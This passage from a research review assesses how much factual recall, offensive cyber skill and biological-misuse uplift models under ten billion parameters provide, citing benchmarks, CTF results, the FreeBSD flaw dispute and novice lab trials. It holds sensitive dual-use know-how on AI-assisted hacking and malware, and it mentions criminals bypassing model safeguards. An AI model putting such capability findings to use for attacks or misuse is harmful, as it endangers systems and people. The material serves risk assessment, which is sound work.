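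One of the facts is the name of the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether the model had encoded it, the team gave the model the Wikipedia text up to the bassist's name. In one task the model finished the sentence, and in the other it answered a question placed after the same text. A fact counted as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task.

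The recall test had four questions, asked with the text removed. Two asked for the bassist and two, in reverse, asked which band he had formed. To pass, a model had to get all four right more than half the time. The recognition test used the same four questions with four options each.

The table gives the results for the Gemma 3 models. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

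| Gemma 3 model | Facts encoded | Facts recalled without reasoning | Share of encoded facts recalled without reasoning | Share of the remaining encoded facts recovered by reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 14.3% | 1.0% | 6% | 4% |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.5% | 24% | 11% |
| 12 billion | 63.8% | 23.8% | 37% | 18% |
| 27 billion | 76.4% | 36.8% | 47% | 21% |

The 4-billion-parameter model encodes about four times as many facts as it recalls, so a test of recall alone would badly understate what it stores. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded with one success out of two but as recalled only with four out of four. Even so, the model had encoded a little over a third of the facts it failed to recall, compared with about a seventh for the 1-billion-parameter model.

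Small models seem to be worse at both storing facts and recalling them. As Gemma models get larger, the share of encoded facts they can recall rises from 6% to 47%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve its access, noting that stored but inaccessible facts make up a growing share of all facts tested. But that share can grow even as recall improves, because a larger model has more stored facts that it could fail to recall.

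The paper's main conclusion, that recall limits models more than storage does, comes from much larger models. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It recalled 63% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 85% from the most-visited, a far larger gap.

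The Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters did not follow this pattern, and a fact's popularity mattered much more to whether they had encoded it at all. So when a phone-sized model fails to recall a rare fact, the reason is still mostly that it never stored it. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because models were likely to have learned its contents, so encoding rates for obscure technical details are probably lower.

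The recognition tests provide another sign of hidden knowledge. Most models were worse at recalling the band from the bassist (the reverse question) than the bassist from the band. When the models were given answers to choose from, that disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models had stored the connection in both directions. The improvement may also have occurred because the wrong options for the reverse questions were easier to eliminate.

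In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden facts in the internal states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 answers from each model to each of about 1,700 questions, and added the right answer if it was missing. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal states to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the model's own probabilities did. By this measure, the models held on average 40% more knowledge than they expressed, with a gap of 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

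Asking the model repeatedly would not reveal such a fact. The classifier can identify the right answer only if someone supplies it as a candidate, so this kind of knowledge is more useful for checking an answer than for finding one. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test has a similar limitation, because a person who has the text leading up to a fact can usually read the next sentence. An expert might be able to write a passage close enough to the original text to make the model recall the fact, but a novice probably could not.

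### Whether reasoning recovers stored facts

When models trained to reason reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall directly. Small models recovered a smaller share. Among the Gemma models, the share fell from 21% with 27 billion parameters to 11% with 4 billion and 4% with 1 billion.

Google had not specially trained these Gemma models to reason, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to think step by step. With this prompt, the three larger models got more questions right at least once in eight attempts, but got fewer right almost every time. The prompt seems mainly to have made their guesses more varied.

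Special training doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-4.1 also lacked it and still recovered about a third of its inaccessible facts. Newer phone-sized models such as Gemma 4 E2B reason before answering, so they may be able to recover more than Gemma 3 did.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested models that had all received reasoning training. The table shows their scores on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions.

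| Model | Parameters | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 11.8% | 12.7% |
| Olmo 3 Think | 7 billion | 41.4% | 55.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 45.2% | 60.1% |

Reasoning barely helped the smallest model, even though it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. But the comparison may understate the benefit. The same model solved about 65% of competition mathematics problems whether reasoning was on or off, which suggests that it still worked through problems in its answers when reasoning was turned off. The study also includes no model between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, where most phone-sized models fall.

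*Thinking to Recall* suggests why a small model might gain less. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated many times. Its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so extra computation helps even when the text contains no information about the question.

Recalling related facts helps too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the wrong name, but it gave the right one after listing the kings in order. The researchers also took only the related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement of the answer, and supplied them to the model with reasoning turned off. It kept most of the benefit.

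A small model has fewer related facts to draw on and is more likely to make some up. When every fact in Gemini's reasoning was true, 41% of its final answers on SimpleQA Verified were right, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains part of that gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. They also found that less capable models gained proportionally more from reasoning. However, the smallest model they tested had 32 billion parameters, and the results for Gemma 3 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model suggest this trend doesn't continue down to phone size.

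A developer can also train a model specifically to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt rewarded gpt-oss-20b for correct trivia answers, which raised its TriviaQA score from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, whose questions are much more obscure, the score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, an increase that was not statistically significant. In Li's probes, too, the gains from reasoning were largest for moderately obscure facts.

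Stored facts and reasoning skill are therefore not fully separate, because better reasoning can help a model recall more of the facts it has stored. Suppose reasoning training let a model like Gemma 3 4B recover 40% to 65% of the facts it has stored but cannot recall, as it seems to in much larger models. The share of Wikipedia facts it could recall would rise from about 10% to between 23% and 32%. It would still lack most of the 57% it had never stored.

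## Offensive cyber performance of models under ten billion parameters

Gaps in a small model's memory should matter less in cybersecurity than in most technical fields, because the target reveals much of what an attacker needs to know. A program's source code contains its flaws, standard commands list a computer's files and settings, and a failed command usually returns an error message. A model can read all this in its prompt without having memorized it. It can also find out within seconds whether an attempt worked and, if not, try another.

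The same advantages help small models in contest programming, but an attack is messier than a contest problem. Small models do much better on some parts of an attack than on others. Answering security questions mostly requires stored knowledge, while finding a flaw in given code requires careful reading. Completing an attack on a test system also requires planning, correct commands and recovery from mistakes over many steps.

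### Security questions and simulated break-ins

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) tested models on three kinds of task. Models answered 500 multiple-choice questions about known threats, and labeled functions as flawed or sound in two samples of 500. In a simulated break-in, the model started with control of one computer in a network and had up to 100 moves to take over the others. It chose each move from three types and the simulation worked out the result, so this task measures planning and not the ability to write attack code.

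The table gives scores out of 100. The first two columns are roughly the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two samples of functions. The last two show the share of computers the model controlled at the end.

| Model | Parameters | Security questions | Spotting flaws | Regular network | Irregular network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | – | 25.0 | 48.9 | 19.4 | 22.2 |
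| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 50.6 | 46.2 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 58.4 | 46.5 | 9.7 | 16.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4 billion | 71.0 | 44.6 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 60.6 | 49.1 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 69.8 | 51.0 | 77.8 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 69.6 | 57.7 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | undisclosed | 74.2 | 56.3 | 100 | 100 |

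Model size made a moderate difference on the questions and a much larger one in the break-ins. After correction for blind guessing, Llama 3.2 3B scored about 45% on the questions and Llama 3.1 70B about 60%. In the regular network of 12 computers, the 3B model took over an average of 0.2 computers beyond its first, while the 70B model took over 8.3. Phi-3.5-mini scored slightly higher than the 70B model on the questions but never got past its first computer.

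Random moves worked better than any model with 4 billion parameters or fewer, probably because random moves vary, while a model that does poorly may keep repeating a move that has already failed.

These results count against a simple version of the skill view, in which shrinking a model removes facts and leaves skill intact. Planning an attack over dozens of moves is a procedural skill, and the small models had almost none of it. But the results date from 2024, before reasoning training was common in models of this size. Prompting the models to think step by step did little to make up for that. It raised the 3B model's average over the two networks from 13.2% to 15.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 56.3% to 73.3%. Prompt length may also have lowered the small models' scores, because the prompt included the history of earlier moves and small models handle long prompts poorly.

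The flaw-spotting scores say little about size because even the best models were close to guessing.

### Beginner capture-the-flag tasks

Newer phone-sized models can complete some attacks from start to finish. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B at 4 bits per weight, each in under 6 GB of memory. Each model ran commands on an isolated test computer, read the output, and continued until it submitted the right hidden string or stopped.

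The tasks came from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and the hardest were at the level of a junior security professional. The published percentages imply that there were 81 tasks in total.

| Number of tries | Solved by E2B | Solved by E4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 31% |
| 3 | 22% | 35% |
| 4 | 23% | 38% |
| 5 | 25% | 41% |

The figures for one try come from each model's first run. E4B's score in that run was slightly above its five-run average of 23%.

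A model that has a chance p of solving a task on each independent try has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of solving it at least once in n tries. If all the tasks had been equally hard, E2B would have solved 54% of them within five tries at its average success rate, and E4B 73%. The actual figures are far lower because the models solved some tasks repeatedly but never solved most of them. Quick retries therefore help an attacker only on tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

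Retries can partly make up for size. E2B solved as many tasks in five tries as E4B did in one, though it used nearly five times as many tokens. A single try took about 2,500 tokens on average, or roughly two minutes' work for a phone generating 20 tokens a second. (The experiments ran on desktop graphics cards.)

Small models often fail because a task is too long. Command output piles up in the prompt until the model stops following its instructions, invents commands or repeats itself. Nordio and Lotto tried splitting each difficult task into separate attempts to keep output from old failures from filling the prompt. E4B then solved 39% of the tasks, close to its result for five ordinary tries, with about a third fewer tokens. E2B solved only 19%, slightly fewer than with two ordinary tries. Splitting tasks this way seems to help only a model that is already fairly capable.

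The two Gemma models may also be better at this than most models of their size. Nordio and Lotto dropped several others, including the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, because at 4 bits they kept reasoning until they ran out of space. On the other hand, the models they tested were allowed to give up on a task, and the researchers suspect this may have made them quit hard tasks too early.

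These scores are difficult to translate into a risk to real systems. The tasks have been public for years, so the models may have trained on published solutions. Every task is also solvable, and the test confirms when the model has found the right string. An attacker facing a real system doesn't know whether the system has a usable flaw, and may have to avoid being noticed.

The most capable models are far ahead of those under ten billion parameters. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body.

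### Below two billion parameters

*From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest model that could write working programs for an intruder who has already broken into a computer. It tested seven models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The models with fewer than 300 million parameters never produced a working program, and those with 360 and 500 million sometimes did. Only the largest, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, succeeded reliably on both of the study's tasks, and only with the most favorable instructions.

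The smaller models mostly broke the rules of the programming language or ignored the requirements, while the largest model's failed programs more often got as far as running. When Hortea and colleagues gave each model up to ten rounds of error messages, the largest improved steadily, but the smaller ones gained little or nothing because their programs were too far from working for the messages to help.

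The threshold of 1.5 billion parameters is approximate because it rests on one model, which specializes in programming. The team didn't test quantized models or train the models further. Their tasks were short and well defined, and they conclude that models this small aren't yet reliable enough to replace hand-written malware. Someone who can already obtain malware gains little from a model that writes it.

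### The dispute over the FreeBSD flaw

The most widely quoted evidence for small models in cybersecurity concerns finding flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. The showcased results included finding a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and Anthropic reported that Mythos had also written a working attack for it by itself.

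In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described giving the flawed function to eight cheaper models and asking each to assess its security. All eight found the flaw. The smallest with a stated size, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

The model is larger than that phone-sized figure suggests, with 20 billion parameters in total. At 4 bits each, they need about 10 GB, compared with 2 GB for a model with 4 billion. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced also stores 20 billion parameters, but it chooses its experts less flexibly, so the result may not apply to it. The other models in the test with known sizes have at least 31 billion parameters in total. The test therefore provides no direct evidence about models under ten billion.

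The task was also much easier than searching for an unknown flaw. Fort acknowledges that the models received the relevant code in isolation, often with hints, and calls their performance an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The models had no tools and did not have to produce a working attack. On a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, only gpt-oss-120b gave the full explanation, and gpt-oss-20b missed the main points.

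A more serious problem emerged after publication, when a reader gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested both versions three times on most of the models. The results for the repaired code were poor:

| Model | Total parameters | Flawed code reported as flawed | Repaired code judged safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
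| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A program that called every function flawed would also have scored eight out of eight in the original test. Gpt-oss-20b did better than that because it described the real flaw correctly, but it failed to distinguish the fixed code from the flawed code. False alarms on fixed code waste both attackers' and defenders' time. They may also explain some of the difference from DefenderBench, where models had to separate flawed functions from sound ones and mostly failed.

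Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran a less guided test for *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Its researchers gave five large models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight tries at each of the two flaws. None of the 80 tries produced a fully correct answer, and only three named the right function as the main finding with a partly correct explanation. Results improved greatly when the researchers supplied only the relevant function, and all three of the leading commercial models correctly identified the FreeBSD flaw in every try.

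Large models seldom found the flaws without guidance. Semgrep didn't test a phone-sized model, but one would probably do no better. Semgrep would have graded a model as wrong if it reported a different, real flaw in the same file.

Both companies also have a commercial interest in the dispute. AISLE, which Fort founded, sells a system that can use many models, and Semgrep's software can narrow down the code before a model sees it. Their results agree on the main point, that models do far better once something else has picked out the right code.

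### Scanning whole codebases

In *System Over Model*, Fort tested whether a program can pick out the relevant code by feeding a model every file in turn. His scanner has a cheap model summarize each file's security-relevant features, look for flaws, and then review each suspected flaw several times to remove false alarms. He ran it on the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours, and all the experiments together cost less than $100.

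Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic review. Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, and the FreeBSD security team was still assessing its severity when he published.

The model that scanned the system was gpt-5.4-nano, a small commercial model of undisclosed size, so this is weak evidence about models that run on phones. Fort tested gpt-oss-20b only on files he had chosen. Given the whole file containing the showcased FreeBSD flaw, it found the flaw in two of three runs. In three runs on the repaired version, it never falsely reported that flaw. In the earlier test, which had no repeated review, it had done so every time, so the procedure around the model evidently corrected much of its weakness.

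This partly answers Semgrep, because the model had to search a whole file of more than 1,600 lines. But the scanner missed most of the harder flaws that Fort's company had found earlier in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. An expert also had to sort the real flaws from false alarms, and a novice using the same scanner might get hundreds of reports without knowing which were real. Finding a flaw is also only the first step in an attack.

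The method could also work with a phone-sized model, which needs less compute per pass and so can make more passes. The model would have to find real flaws often enough, and its false alarms would have to differ from one run to the next, because repetition can filter out random errors but not a mistake the model makes every time.

### Where stored facts still matter

A model that is given code in its prompt still needs background knowledge. To notice a flaw, it has to know what that type of flaw looks like. To attack a running system whose code it can't see, it needs to know how the software normally behaves, which versions have known weaknesses, and how to use the relevant tools. Many of these facts are common in training text, but details of an obscure industrial device or old business software may be very rare.

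Hortea and colleagues found that their models did much worse in a less common programming language than in a popular one, even on the same task. This is a clear sign that a model able to solve a problem in one language can still fail in another because it hasn't learned that language well enough.

Documents can fill some of these gaps. Zhang and colleagues gave models a sample of 100 security questions along with the web pages the questions were based on. The pages raised Llama 3.2 3B's score by 27 points, slightly more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored substantially lower with them. A 3-billion-parameter model can therefore make good use of security information, at least when someone has already found the right page.

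Fort's scanner supplies facts in another way, through instructions that describe common types of flaw. The knowledge comes from the person who wrote the instructions, and anyone who uses the scanner benefits from it. Expertise is easier to share this way in cybersecurity than in many fields, because one expert can put the method into a program that others run.

### Whether attackers use models this small

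Attackers use AI, and some of them use open models. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access to commercial models. It added that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness.

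An open model with hundreds of billions of parameters can still be cheap to use, because an attacker can rent a server to run it or pay a hosting company by the token. The agency's description therefore fits models far too large for a phone. The same is true of the result in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, in which an open model that companies can host themselves beat Mythos at finding one type of website flaw, at a cost of $4.29 a run.

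Known criminal use mainly involves larger models. According to Hortea and colleagues, earlier research found that criminals mostly use cloud-based models, either bypassing their safeguards or choosing versions without any. They also describe a research prototype of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files for payment) that generates its own code using local models. The smaller of its two models was gpt-oss-20b, which they consider too demanding to run unnoticed on a victim's machine.

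An attacker with an internet connection would save little money by choosing a model as small as Gemma 4 E4B, because a much better one is available for almost nothing. Fort lists gpt-oss-20b at $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.11 per million output tokens, so a typical capture-the-flag attempt of 2,500 tokens would cost a small fraction of a cent.

A phone-sized model would make more sense for someone who wanted to leave no record with a hosting company, or for malware that has to work without contacting a server. For the malware, though, the model's size is again a problem. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes up about 0.75 GB at 4 bits, and Hortea and colleagues point out that heavy memory and processor use could reveal the malware.

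## Facts, reasoning and laboratory skill in biological misuse

Misusing biology takes laboratory skill as well as facts and reasoning, because a person has to carry out a model's advice by hand on living material. In programming, by contrast, a model can run its own faulty code and read the error message. Model size may not matter much if would-be misusers mainly lack laboratory skill, but a large model could help a good deal more than a phone-sized one if they mainly lack facts or troubleshooting ability.

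### The argument that bench skill is the barrier

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words. For example, a baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but a written recipe conveys this badly. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate laboratory work requires muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire from hands-on mentors and not from reading.

The argument that the difficulty of laboratory work protects against biological weapons predates language models. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) examined past state programs, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that gathering the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee success. In her later book of the same title, which draws on archives and interviews with scientists from those programs, she argues that lack of access to specialized knowledge is the greatest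 barrier, and that living organisms behave unpredictably because they react to their surroundings and to how people handle them. The programs rarely achieved what their governments expected, however much they spent.

An essay in The New Atlantis (2011) argues that growing complexity has made tacit knowledge more important, even as tools have improved. One piece of evidence is a scientific journal that publishes videos of experiments because written methods leave out subtle details. (This also suggests that people can learn some tacit knowledge from a screen.) George Mason University (2024), summarizing an interview with Ouagrham-Gormley, extends the argument to AI tools, which create problems that take new expertise to solve.

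The historical evidence comes from organizations whose staff had colleagues and manuals but no AI model to consult, so it can't show how much a model would help someone working alone.

### The reply that models can coach

Dario Amodei replies directly to this argument with his worry about a model that guides someone through a process for weeks, as tech support does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives his worry some support. Every frontier model the institute now tests beats human experts on written questions about common problems in biology and chemistry experiments. The experts score 44%, and the best models score almost 90% higher than that, or roughly 83%. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts on questions that included photographs of the kind a confused novice might send.

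An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs accepts that AI may help experts diagnose failed experiments, but says they will still need hands-on trial and error. It says tacit knowledge includes both tips that an expert could put into words and personal skill that a scientist builds over years of practice, and it objects to definitions that cover only the tips.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

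The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures the practical troubleshooting skill that a coach would need. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to Reflection AI, the full test has 279 questions, of which 107 need no images. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model or person gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one.

This makes guessing much less effective than on WMDP. Random guessing gets a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question about 0.1% of the time. It also makes modest differences in knowledge produce large differences in score. If every question had six statements and a test-taker judged each one correctly with probability a, independently of the others, the expected score would be a⁶. The last column below estimates a by taking the sixth root of each score. The first three scores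 come from a trial described in the next part, and Beam's comes from the text-only questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Who took the test | Score | Implied accuracy per statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 61% |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% | 78% |
| Novices with frontier models | 27.7% | 81% |
| Reflection AI's Beam, alone | 52.0% | 90% |

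A model that classified 70% of statements correctly would score only 12% on the VCT. A phone-sized model could therefore score very low and still contain a fair amount of virology knowledge.

Published VCT scores for phone-sized models are hard to find. The closest case is Code World Model, with 32 billion parameters. Meta included the VCT and other troubleshooting tests in its assessment and reports that the model did no better in biology and chemistry than three larger open models. Code World Model is about ten times the size of a typical phone model, so the result is weak evidence of how much troubleshooting ability remains at 3 billion parameters.

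### Novices working at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people with little or no experience of biological experiments complete eight sets of computer-based tasks. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had frontier models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

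Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a large gain of about 3.4-fold. The paper describes people with models as "4.16 times more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats this, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

The VCT result is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from only ten novices, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, who alternated between working with and without models. They had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30, so the extra time may explain part of the novices' lead. On a test of basic molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%.

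The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices apparently added little in those cases and sometimes rejected good advice. This suggests the gains came mostly from the models' own knowledge and reasoning, which a phone-sized model might not match.

For one long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper at the start. The group with models scored 53.4% and the group without them 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper let participants read rather than search for information. If so, much of the models' value on other tasks came from finding or recalling facts. But only about 15 people did this task, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models' reasoning.

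An analysis of the participants' written answers points toward reasoning instead. Access to models raised the share of answers showing a major error correction by an estimated 37 percentage points. The raw figures are much less striking, since 17% of participants with models ever showed such a correction, compared with 10% of those without. The trial can't separate the two explanations.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar overall benefit in a narrower task, writing a laboratory plan. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute does not give the success rates, so this figure can't be converted into a change in probability.

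### Novices working in a laboratory

The largest public trial of laboratory work found a much smaller effect. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks, three of which formed the core of a dual-use procedure. The organizers supplied the equipment and materials but no instructions.

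Participants in the model group could use any current model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. In that group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without models.

That comparison is weak because so few people succeeded. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models slightly lowering success or substantially raising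 it, but not with the large gains seen on computer-based tasks.

The results across tasks fit poorly with a simple version of the tacit-knowledge argument. One core task required clean handling and judging by eye whether living cells were healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of participants with only the internet succeeded, many more than the organizers had expected. Among those with models, 69% succeeded, about six days sooner on average. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial's organizers also report modest signs that models helped with tasks involving tacit knowledge.

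Models helped less with a design task that depended on exact details. Participants had to analyze sequences and choose the right materials, and the models often got both wrong. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as those of people without models. The group with models was ahead at all of the 22 steps tracked across the trial's four tasks except the final step of this one. Reliable technical detail seems to have been a bottleneck in the laboratory even for frontier models.

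Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. This supports the idea that some tacit knowledge is easier to show than to describe, but it also means a beginner can learn some of it without a mentor. The trial left out much of what Ouagrham-Gormley had in mind, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

A smaller trial points in the same direction as the positive results but adds little evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no bench experience to use either OpenAI's o1 plus the internet or the internet alone. Three of the five people with o1 finished a three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference,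 a gap at least that large in its favor would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

The evidence is mixed on whether heavier use of a model leads to better results. In the UK AI Security Institute's laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no significant link in the one task they analyzed, but their estimate was positive and very uncertain, so the two results may not conflict. Diligence could also explain a link, because more diligent people may both use the model more and do better work.

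All these participants were new to laboratory work, though half of those in Hong and colleagues' trial came from biological fields. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no significant evidence that prior biology experience changed the benefit in the one task they analyzed, but most of their participants had little such experience.

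### How Reflection AI combined tests and a trial

Reflection AI used both kinds of evidence in deciding whether to release Beam, its 501-billion-parameter open model. Beam outscored experts on knowledge tests, with 52% on the text-only VCT questions compared with their 21.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, it scored 61%, the highest of 13 models, compared with the 31% that Reflection AI uses as its reference for experts.

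The company also ran a trial with 20 people with no science background. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a dangerous project, relying only on the assigned model, and an expert graded the plan. Nobody carried out any laboratory work. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

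The trial had no group without AI, so it did not directly measure uplift. It still limits how large the uplift could have been in this setting, because a group without AI could not have scored below zero. But the limit is loose, because with one success in ten, the true share of similar people who could make some progress with Beam might be as high as 45%.

Refusals may also explain part of Beam's low result. On a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. Reflection AI concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The trial better supports the conclusion that a model with a high VCT score doesn't readily turn a novice into a competent planner, at least within five hours.

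### What follows for a 3-billion-parameter model

Every model named in these trials is either far larger than a phone-sized model or a commercial frontier model of undisclosed size. If the best models of mid-2025 gave beginners at most a modest advantage in the laboratory, a model with much less knowledge would probably not give them a larger one.

Since the trials, small models have improved much more in reasoning than in how many obscure facts they store. A current phone-sized model such as VibeThinker-3B may reason better in some respects than the models in the trials. Extending the trial results down to phone-sized models is therefore more reliable for tasks that depend on technical detail than for tasks that depend on reasoning alone.

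The large gains on computer-based tasks don't carry over to phone-sized models in the same way. A model improves its user's answers only if it is right more often than the user would be with a search engine and the user can tell when to trust it. Frontier models evidently met both conditions. A 3-billion-parameter model might help less, or it might make a trusting novice less accurate than the internet alone would. Running the same trial with a phone-sized model would settle this, and testing one on the VCT would be a cheap first step.

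### Slow feedback and the cost of a wrong answer

Feedback is usually slower in biology than in cybersecurity. In the Los Alamos trial, the first two days each ended with an overnight wait before participants could see whether the work had succeeded. If each of a model's plans independently has a 10% chance of working, a user needs ten attempts on average. Ten attempts take two and a half hours at 15 minutes each, or a month at three days each.

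Meta made a similar distinction in its scoring. It counted a cyber challenge as solved if a model succeeded in any of ten attempts of up to 15 minutes each, reasoning that attackers can try more than once. For biology, it reported average scores.

A failed experiment is also harder to interpret than a failed program, because the result may look the same whether the cause was a wrong number, an old ingredient or clumsy handling. Romero-Severson and colleagues saw a simple version of this problem while preparing their trial, when an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A wrong quantity is harder to notice than a missing button.

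This suggests that a poor memory for facts is a greater handicap in biology, and the wrong materials in Hong and colleagues' trial are consistent with this. But slow feedback can't fully explain why that design task was difficult, because participants could get test results within 24 hours and try as often as they liked. No trial has varied the speed of feedback or the accuracy of the model's facts while keeping everything else the same.

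The contrast between the two fields also has exceptions. Some biology is done entirely on a computer, where a program can check the result. On one such design task, novices with models scored 78% and those without them scored 17%, the largest gap in Zhang and colleagues' study. Quick feedback in cybersecurity doesn't guarantee success either. Meta's four models, with 32 billion parameters or more, failed to take over any of ten practice machines, even with ten attempts and the answer to any step they missed. On another set of attack tasks, Meta found that the models guessed too much and used debugging tools too little.

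How quickly and clearly a task exposes a mistake therefore seems to matter more than its field. Small models do worst on tasks that expose mistakes slowly, because they usually make up the obscure facts they lack. An experienced biologist might catch an invented detail before starting work, while a novice might spend days on it and then blame the failure on poor technique.
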